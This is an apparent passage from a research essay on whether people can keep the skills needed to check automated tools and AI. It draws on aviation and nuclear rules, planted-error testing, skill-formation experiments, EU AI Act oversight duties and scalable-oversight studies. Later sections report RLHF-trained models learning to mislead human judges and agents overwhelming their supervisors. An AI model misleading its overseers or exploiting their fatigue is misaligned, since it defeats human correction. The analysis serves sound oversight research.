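Some regulators already set a minimum amount of practice. *Operators' Licenses* (1987, as amended), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to remain active. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours, including a tour of the whole plant, under another operator's direction before returning.

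Operators may spend a shift in the control room doing little more than watching automatic systems, and Bainbridge argued that watching does not preserve the skill to take over from them. The rules therefore also require operators to pass a written examination and an annual operating test. In the standard training programme, operators practise responding to a list of events at the controls or in a simulator. They practise losses of coolant and electrical power every year, and a faulty automatic control system and failed nuclear instruments every two years. The two-yearly exercises are the most similar to recognising a tool error. Plants may use a different programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

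These rules may change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the regulations for operators' licences among those under revision. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), it would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

The rule for airline pilots requires much less. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

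The rule does not require pilots to make these takeoffs and landings without automation, and three in 90 days is very few. The long-haul captains in one of Haslbeck's simulator studies had averaged about three times that many landings, and some still strayed outside the limits allowed in a licensing test when they flew by hand.

### What the 2016 audit found

The Federal Aviation Administration knew little about how often pilots flew by hand, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Its officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis confirmed this.

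The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot in daily operations. Two discouraged hand flying under normal conditions, and one of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

Training did not clearly make up for the lost practice. None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed at the nine airlines specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. Official proficiency tests also allowed some automation. A pilot who conducted such tests for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of a mistake. Passing was therefore weak evidence that a pilot could fly without the autopilot.

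Pilots' manual skill had to be tested, because their reported habits were not a reliable guide to it. The auditors cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Meeting FAA standards required a 4 on a five-point scale. Using only basic instruments, the pilots averaged from 3.2 for takeoffs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while it waits.

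Training also gave little attention to checking the automation. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, which includes watching the flight path and the automation. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess this skill except by listening to what pilots called out.

The FAA agreed with the auditors' recommendation to set standards for whether pilots get enough manual practice, and said its 2013 training rule already met it. The rule added exercises such as flying an arrival by hand and responding to unreliable airspeed readings, but airlines did not have to comply until 2019. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra practice would be enough. The agency also declined to base monitoring training on metrics.

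Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow from the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people have to find, not on hours. This seems better than counting landings or shifts, although it depends on having a good test.

### Planting errors in real work

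Airport baggage screening uses seeded errors during ordinary work. Software inserts a false image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software tells the screener that the image was false. If the screener passes the bag, the software records a miss and notifies the screener.

Screeners thus practise finding objects they might otherwise never see in years of work, without knowing which bag is the test. Their supervisors can measure a hit rate without waiting for a real bomb. That rate may not apply to a new kind of weapon that looks unlike the stored images, and real bombs are too rare to test this directly.

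Offices can likewise plant errors in spreadsheets or structural calculations, and the results can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a manager plants 50 errors in a year's work, and the reviewers find 30 of them (60%) along with 12 real errors. If they also found 60% of the real errors, there were 12/0.60 = 20, and 8 remain. But if real errors are harder to find and the reviewers caught only 30% of them, there were 40, and 28 remain.

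Aurigemma and Panko's spreadsheet results suggest that planted errors are a better guide to how well people check than to how well software does.

An office also needs to count false alarms, since reviewers who know about the planted errors may start to flag everything. Someone has to list the planted errors and remove them before the work goes to a client. Even 50 planted errors a year give only a rough score for one person. For someone who finds 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 74%.

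Seeded cases can also reveal automation bias. In the example with the intermediate checker, people alone have a d′² of 2.71 and the checker alone has 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96. If they reach only 7.5, the people may be deferring to the checker when it is wrong, or both may be missing the same errors. Repeating the checker's own test on recent work could expose a failure that its users have not noticed.

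### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

Another way to keep people practising is to have them reach their own decision before they see the software's output. Early mammography software came with instructions to do this, but the 2004 British experiment suggests that instructions alone are not enough.

A stricter version would hide the software's output until the reader had recorded a decision. The reader could still search less carefully, knowing help was coming, but the clinic would have a record of unaided decisions to compare with later diagnoses. The clinic could also let readers add recalls after seeing the software's marks but not cancel any they had already made. Readers could then no longer drop a correct recall because of the software, although more healthy women would return for tests.

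Some experimental evidence supports making people think first. Gan and Gan cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues which, according to its title, found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These features push users to think for themselves instead of quickly accepting a suggestion. The finding is evidence that they reduce automation bias, but it doesn't show that people keep their skills over several years.

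The main drawback is that software saves little of the expert's time if every case needs a full unaided decision. An organisation could use the procedure for only a random sample of cases, which would provide both practice and an ongoing measure of what experts detect unaided. Experts might make a special effort on the sampled cases if they knew which ones they were, so they would have to find out only after recording their decisions. The organisation would therefore have to withhold the software's answer at first in every case, which would lose some of the time saved.

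### Simulators and unaided shifts

Of these methods, simulation has the best evidence for teaching particular skills. A 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, found that simulator training with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. Simulators can also present rare failures without endangering anyone.

People who practise the same failures repeatedly may mainly get better at the exercise. In a 2013 NASA study described by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, pilots faced abnormal events both predictably, as is common in airline training, and under less predictable conditions. The study concluded that pilots' training may not carry over well to real flights. It recommended turning off the automation during training so that pilots learn to recognise a problem without an alert. The equivalent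 for an engineer would be to review a set of computer models without knowing which, if any, have the wrong supports.

Rotation, or regularly working without the tool for some of the time, exposes people to the variety of real cases. The evidence for it comes from colonoscopy and is inconsistent. The Japanese and Polish endoscopists all worked both with and without AI, but only the Polish ones got worse at finding adenomas unaided. Neither study compared doctors who rotated with doctors who always had AI, so neither can show whether rotation protects skill.

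Rotation may also be unfair to the people whose cases are checked without the tool, if the tool would have helped. Where the work can wait, an organisation can avoid this by having someone check a case alone and then running the software before anyone acts on the result. A radiology department could do this with mammograms, but it would be harder in colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to examine the patient a second time.

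## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

People who let AI do an unfamiliar task usually learn less than people who do it themselves, and they miss out on practice at finding mistakes. It is much less clear whether AI makes experts lose skills they already have. Most experiments with generative AI, which writes text or code on request, last minutes or weeks, so they are better evidence about missed learning than about skill loss.

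### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web and read instructions. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

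The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. An average member of the AI group would have scored lower than about three quarters of the other group. The estimate is rough because each group had only 26 people. Its 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years' programming experience, so experienced people can also miss out on learning when their work involves something new to them.

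Shen and Tamkin built the quiz around the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. The gap between the groups was widest on debugging questions, which involve finding and explaining an error, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. A likely reason is that the programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out what had gone wrong each time. The breakdown by question type is less certain than the overall result, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and the quiz had only 14 questions.

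The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
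| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Those who had the assistant check and fix their code scored lowest, perhaps because they had handed the assistant the work that teaches debugging.

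But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in their scores may not come from how they used it. A curious or well-informed programmer may ask better questions and would also score well without help. The best result in the table comes from only two people. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to study the library than someone who would need it the following week.

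Shen and Tamkin tested people only once, straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap between groups would have closed or widened with time. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice. Those with AI did better on the programming task, 89% against 69%, but remembered less of the content. They scored 41% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 53% for students without AI, and 39% against 52% two days later. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference arose while they were learning. For part of the quiz, however, students had to recall a line from their own program, which tests memory more than skill.

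### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people from an online research platform. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

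| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues tried to screen out people who could not do fractions by excluding anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The final sample lost 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. For the second experiment, they selected people with a short test before anyone had used AI. The gap in problems solved was then 6 percentage points, or 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 17 points in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

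The AI group may have had less practice or been less willing to make an effort, but they did not lose the skill, because adults do not forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, which makes unaided work feel harder. A similar change of habit could explain why Polish endoscopists found fewer growths on days without AI. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately.

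In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Differences between the people who chose each approach could explain part of this gap. The 37 people in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, which had no assistant. AI use cannot explain that difference, so it must reflect chance or the kind of person who ignores an assistant.

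The scores of participants who sought answers are better evidence that the answers were the problem. Those scores fell by 11 points from the earlier test, while the comparison group's hardly changed, although the final problems were harder for everyone.

### When people learned more with AI

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. They practised in four 90-minute sessions, according to *The enrichment paradox* (2026). Students with unrestricted access got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of that loss.

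Some students have learned more with AI than without it. Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues in which 194 physics students took one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor. The class already used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of just listening, and the researchers designed the tutor on the same principles. Students learned more from the tutor in less time, at least when tested straight after each lesson.

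Even an ordinary AI system can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those given AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and they still had an advantage a week later. The delayed gains were larger for students who had asked the AI for explanations than for those who had it write for them, though again the students chose how to use it.

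*Coach not crutch* (2025) found that people who practised writing with an AI tool later wrote better than people who practised alone. But in a second experiment, they did no better than people who had only seen an AI-written cover letter they could not edit, so seeing a good example seems to have been enough to produce the improvement.

These results are compatible with the losses in programming and school mathematics. In the studies where people learned less, they could let the AI do the step that the researchers later tested, such as solving an equation or fixing a program. In those where they learned more, they still had to work through the problem, or the AI gave them an explanation or example they could learn from. The results also depend on what people would have done without the AI, since an explanation helps more if they would otherwise have studied alone than if they would have spent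 the time solving problems.

Working with AI can also have no detectable effect on how well people perform without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI advice and 100 played without it. The AI group finished the assisted round with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with about 22 for the other group. When both groups played without AI, neither did reliably better.

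The largest workplace study followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant over several months. Riva and colleagues report that agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average and kept part of this gain when the system was down. The company had trained the assistant on the work of its best agents, so other agents may have learned from its suggestions. But resolving issues quickly is a different skill from noticing when the assistant is wrong. The most skilled agents also did slightly worse work with it.

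### Patent lawyers after three months

The experiment closest to professional checking involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The economist David Autor and colleagues at Google randomly gave some of them an AI tool for drafting and criticising patents, and training in how to use it. Under the plan set out beforehand in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), lawyers would draft part of a patent and then criticise and correct two sample drafts, once near the start and again three months later. Experts who did not know which lawyers had used AI would score the work.

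In an experiment with 133 patent lawyers, those using AI wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. After three months, all the lawyers corrected a draft without AI. Among senior lawyers, those who had been using the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Lawyers with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain, even though the tool had improved their drafts more than those of senior lawyers.

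The senior lawyers' results on the unaided task are evidence against rapid skill loss. If three months with AI had damaged their judgement, they should have done worse. They may have learned from the tool's criticisms or from the training that came with it.

The result for junior lawyers is far less certain. Only 24 of them took the unaided test, and 7 of those had worked without AI. With groups that small, the true effect could be almost one standard deviation in either direction even if the measured average difference were zero. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the experiment, so the groups may no longer have been comparable by the end. Google supplied the tool and paid for the study.

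Autor nevertheless sees a danger for beginners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes a warning to young professionals about "the illusion of competence". A junior lawyer's AI-assisted draft may look like the work of someone more experienced, so neither the lawyer nor a supervisor can tell from it how much the lawyer has learned.

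### Why confidence is weak evidence of skill

In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Riva and colleagues write that people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and did not test how well they thought. People may sensibly check less when a task is easy or the AI is reliable, and those who already dislike checking may be more inclined to trust the AI.

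In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the last. Participants also answered four mathematical problems, using ChatGPT if they wished, and said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of the answers were correct, but the share of participants who believed their solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher, and a smaller share thought they could prove it.

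The study is too weak to show that checking skill declined. It had no comparison group, and some participants dropped out while new ones joined. The answers reflect both the participants' ability and ChatGPT's. The reported fall in accuracy across the four problems is also hard to interpret. The accuracy figures for the three easier problems (95.2%, 81.0% and 66.7%) match whole numbers of people out of 21, but the 47.8% for the hardest matches 11 out of 23. The percentages may therefore come from different surveys, or some people may have left questions blank.

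There are more general reasons to distrust confidence as a measure of skill. As with spreadsheets, people do not know how many errors they have missed. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that professionals may not notice a decline in their own skills and often play it down. Also, someone who discovers how often an AI system makes plausible mistakes may become better at verifying its answers while feeling less able to do so.

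Self-reports have some value as evidence. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who used AI reported learning less than the others reported, but it took a quiz to show that they were right. Surveys of worry are weaker evidence still. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes one in which 77% of American physicians feared that relying too much on AI would make them lose skills, which shows that the fear is common but not that it is justified.

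### From an hour's learning to a career

People who practise with AI can score lower than a comparison group without having lost any skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, explains that the result depends on what the comparison group did. Suppose that everyone in three groups can find 50% of the errors in some kind of text. One group practises alone and improves to 70%, another practises with AI and improves to 60%, and the third does something else and stays at 50%. The AI group ends up ten points behind the group that practised alone because it learned less, even though its own score rose by ten points.

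The longest studies are about schools. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their scores on exams without it fell. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) likewise links AI to less study time and less knowledge, using almost three years of data from a commercial mathematics platform. Neither study assigned students to AI at random, so other differences could have contributed. Still, they suggest that the losses found in short experiments can persist after students get used to AI.

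The evidence for experts is much thinner. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. One study they cite measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), 54 adults wrote for 20 minutes in each of three sessions over four months, and those who used AI had poorer recall of what they had written and weaker connections between brain regions during the task. It is reasonable to expect this from people who did less of the writing, and it does not establish that they became worse at writing or checking without AI.

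*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that the field evidence for a decline in skill consists of the disputed Polish colonoscopy study, lessons from aviation, and small or correlational findings. A year-long study of cancer specialists may add to this evidence. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites that study as finding that expertise gradually eroded after early gains in productivity. The erosion would count as skill loss if the specialists, working alone, did worse than before.

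The short experiments are therefore a good guide to what may happen to newcomers and to experts learning something new, but not to what happens to a skill someone has practised for twenty years. Three months of using AI did not visibly harm senior patent lawyers, but the Finnish accountants struggled after years of hardly doing the task at all. Shen and Tamkin also expect more learning to be lost with AI agents than with their chat assistant, because agents leave people even less to do. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

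### Finding errors in what AI produces

Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task alone, which is a related but different skill from checking someone else's work. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz and the patent lawyers' corrections come closest to checking. But the programmers answered questions that the researchers had written, and the plan for the patent study was to rate overall quality rather than count how many known errors each lawyer found.

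Trattner describes two studies of people judging whether claims were true. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, imperfect fact-checks from an AI system could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The experiment measured automation bias while the AI was present, not lasting changes in skill. Rani and colleagues followed people for four weeks as they discussed claims with an AI system. Participants' judgements improved during the discussions, but when they judged new claims immediately afterwards, their accuracy fell from week to week. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because participants grew bored.

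None of these studies tested whether months of working with AI changed how many of its errors people could find on their own. Trattner proposes part of such a test for fact-checking. One group would see the AI's verdict first, a second would have to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, a third would practise without AI, and a fourth would not practise. Later, all four groups would judge new claims without AI. The same design would work for programmers if the final test used AI-written code, some of it sound and some with planted errors.

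## Which lessons carry over to the oversight of AI?

Nobody has measured whether people who work with AI for months can still find its errors, but lawmakers already rely on them to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and many other laws and company policies have similar requirements. Experience with older tools gives good reason to expect that overseers will miss many errors, even if they keep their skills. But AI differs from those tools in ways that make some errors harder to catch and others easier.

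### What the law asks of overseers

Under the AI Act, companies that develop a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override or stop the system when necessary, "remain aware" of automation bias, and understand the system's limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

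The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not say how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Its provision on automation bias also offers less protection than it appears to, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. An overseer may be aware of it and still follow a wrong output.

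These duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the time of that update.

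Most AI that helps accountants, programmers or mathematicians is not high-risk under the Act. Their duty to check it comes from their professions and employers.

### Can people do what these policies ask?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including the draft AI Act, and compares what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight these policies call for.

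| What the policy requires | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A person who approves everything satisfies the rule |
| A person with discretion to override the algorithm | 14 | People often follow bad advice and reject good advice |
| "Meaningful" human oversight | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual components are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

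Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges made the opposite mistake by frequently rejecting an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also thinks oversight policies can do harm. They make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and when it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

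Some overseers do catch errors. Green cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The judges' decisions are also ambiguous evidence. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may be less willing to accept risk, which is a disagreement about policy rather than a failure to recognise an error. Unwillingness to accept risk less easily explains the difference in how the judges treated Black and white defendants.

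Many of the algorithms in Green's survey also predict what a person will do, and nobody can check such a prediction when it is made. A programmer can run code, and an accountant can see whether two totals agree, so Green's evidence applies less to their work. Partial oversight can also be useful. People who search spreadsheets for errors miss about 40% of them, but the 60% they find would otherwise remain.

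Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and win public approval. This seems right, because it would test whether particular people can oversee a particular algorithm instead of relying on a general argument about whether people can oversee AI.

### Do AI agents weaken their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents erodes the skills it requires. A person who uses an agent wants the job finished but is also responsible for stopping the agent if it goes wrong. The agent produces plans, messages and file changes faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After a while, people approve its requests without paying much attention. They also stop doing the work that would have taught them to recognize mistakes.

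The argument's most original step is to consider that developers may use the approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired people approve any plan that is short and confidently worded, training will favour such plans, which people find even easier to approve.

A supervisor's approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good when the supervisor is tired. Suppose that 10% of an agent's plans are bad. If an attentive supervisor approves 95% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, about 3% of the approved plans are bad. If a tired supervisor approves the same share of good plans but 80% of the bad ones, nearly 9% of the approved plans are bad, which is only slightly better than the 10% that would result from approving everything.

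The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others. Decades of research show that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them. Interviews with software developers suggest that this is already happening with agents. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite personal blogs and an anonymous Reddit post, which show that some people find the work tedious but do not show how many errors they miss. Experiments provide good evidence that newcomers learn less when AI does the work.

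The evidence that experts lose skill is weak. It rests largely on the Polish colonoscopy study and the small study of brain activity in essay writers, neither of which involved anyone supervising an agent. The cause of the Polish result is disputed, and a later Norwegian trial did not confirm the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that other researchers have since published a critique of the essay study's analysis and reporting. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and give no example of a deployed agent that became worse in this way.

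Some evidence from earlier technologies points the other way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second result has little bearing on professional checking, and people in good cognitive health may be more likely to use technology in the first place. The calculator studies are more relevant, but students who keep their skills do not necessarily use them. Most of the students given a rigged calculator accepted its wrong answers.

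Mitchell and colleagues are therefore probably right that many people supervise agents badly today. They also predict that supervising agents makes people worse at supervision, which is plausible, but they state it more firmly than their evidence allows.

### How AI differs from the older tools

The Finnish accountants' program only calculated depreciation, so they went on practising the rest of their job. An AI system can write the report, answer the client's questions about it and check the figures. If it takes over all of these tasks, people lose the related work that might have maintained their judgement. They may also start supervising work they never learned to do, such as code in a programming language that is new to them. The older evidence comes mostly from experts checking work in their own field, so it gives too hopeful a picture of this kind of supervision. However, an AI system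 that can do many tasks can also explain them, and senior patent lawyers seem to have become better at making corrections unaided after three months of using one.

Mistakes are also harder to spot in a language model's output than the older evidence suggests. Radiologists quickly learned to dismiss the false marks of early mammography software, but a language model's mistakes come in fluent prose, often with reasons and references. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a confident style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

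Training can make an AI's mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a standard method to train models to produce answers that people approve of. The models became no better at the tasks, but people judging the answers in limited time accepted more of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 points for programming problems. People might have done better with unlimited time, since they could have looked up a reference or run a program.

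Frequent updates have mixed effects on oversight. An overseer learns from experience where a tool tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Suppose that a reviewer has time to read a fifth of a tool's output, knows which fifth contains 80% of the errors, and finds 60% of the errors there. The reviewer then catches 48% of all errors. If an update spreads the errors evenly, the reviewer catches only 12%. Frequent updates also let developers correct faults faster, whereas the fault in Mathematica's determinants lasted for years. People may also be less complacent about a tool that keeps changing than the Finnish accountants were about one that had hardly ever been wrong, though nobody seems to have tested this.

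### Too much to read

The volume of AI output is a new problem, and software companies are already struggling with it. Economists at MIT and the Wharton School studied 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. According to Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), developers who worked alongside AI agents wrote 741% more lines of code. They submitted 65% more "pull requests", the bundles of changes that colleagues review, but released only 20% more finished versions. If these averages can be combined, the average pull request became about five times as long (8.41 ÷ 1.65).

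The economists estimated how easily AI's output can replace the human work that follows, such as review and integration. Their estimate for this "elasticity of substitution" was 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. In the standard formula, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

if both count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity. Each quantity starts at 1. If code rises by 65% and human work stays the same, output rises by 18%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

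Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents did not increase the amount of software companies shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that review times rose by 49% and requests for review nearly doubled. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) calls review the next bottleneck.

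A bottleneck is partly good news, because it suggests that reviewers are not approving everything that arrives. But it also gives companies a strong reason to hurry them. None of these figures show how many errors the reviewers found. In the spreadsheet experiments, people who examined more cells corrected more errors. But they had a small file and nothing else to do, so someone facing thousands of new lines a day would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

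### Results the checker could not have produced

A radiologist can read a mammogram without software, and the Finnish accountants could relearn how to calculate depreciation. But AI increasingly produces work that its overseer could not have done with any amount of practice, so keeping up old skills is less useful for checking that work than the older evidence suggests. That evidence can also make oversight look harder than it is, because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. In AI-written mathematics, for example, a simple program can confirm each step of an argument that no person could have found.

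Overseers' own experience is still useful when they do the same kind of work as the AI. If two models score equally well on automated tests, but experts who grade the models' reports by hand rate one much higher, the experts may have noticed something the tests do not measure, such as whether a report picks out the finding that matters.

An overseer who has never written such a report would have much less to go on.

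### Can AI help people check AI?

Several experiments suggest that when there is too much to read, having another AI read it too can help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did better than both the assistant alone and people without it.

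Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested something closer to professional review in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), training a model to criticise code written by AI. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The people contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, much as radiologists dismiss false marks.

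Another method is to have two AIs argue for different answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read, while two models that had read it argued and quoted from it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. One debater always defended the right answer, which is not guaranteed when nobody knows what it is.

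These experiments used much weaker models than those of 2026. Help from AI also does not always improve results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments as part of the evidence that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the 106 experiments involved older and simpler systems, and their results varied widely.

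The more basic difficulty is that the helper may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so two models may have learned the same false claims. A capable model will also often have corrected the mistakes it could detect before anyone else saw the work, so the errors that remain tend to be ones it is bad at detecting. A similar model will probably be bad at detecting them too.

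Suppose a model's work contains 100 errors and a second model normally finds 80% of errors. It should leave 20. But if 30 of the errors come from something both models learned wrongly, such as an outdated tax rule, the second model will miss all 30 and 14 of the other 70, leaving 44. Adding a third model with the same flaw would still leave about 33.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, random errors would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Language models asked to judge work also often favour their own output.

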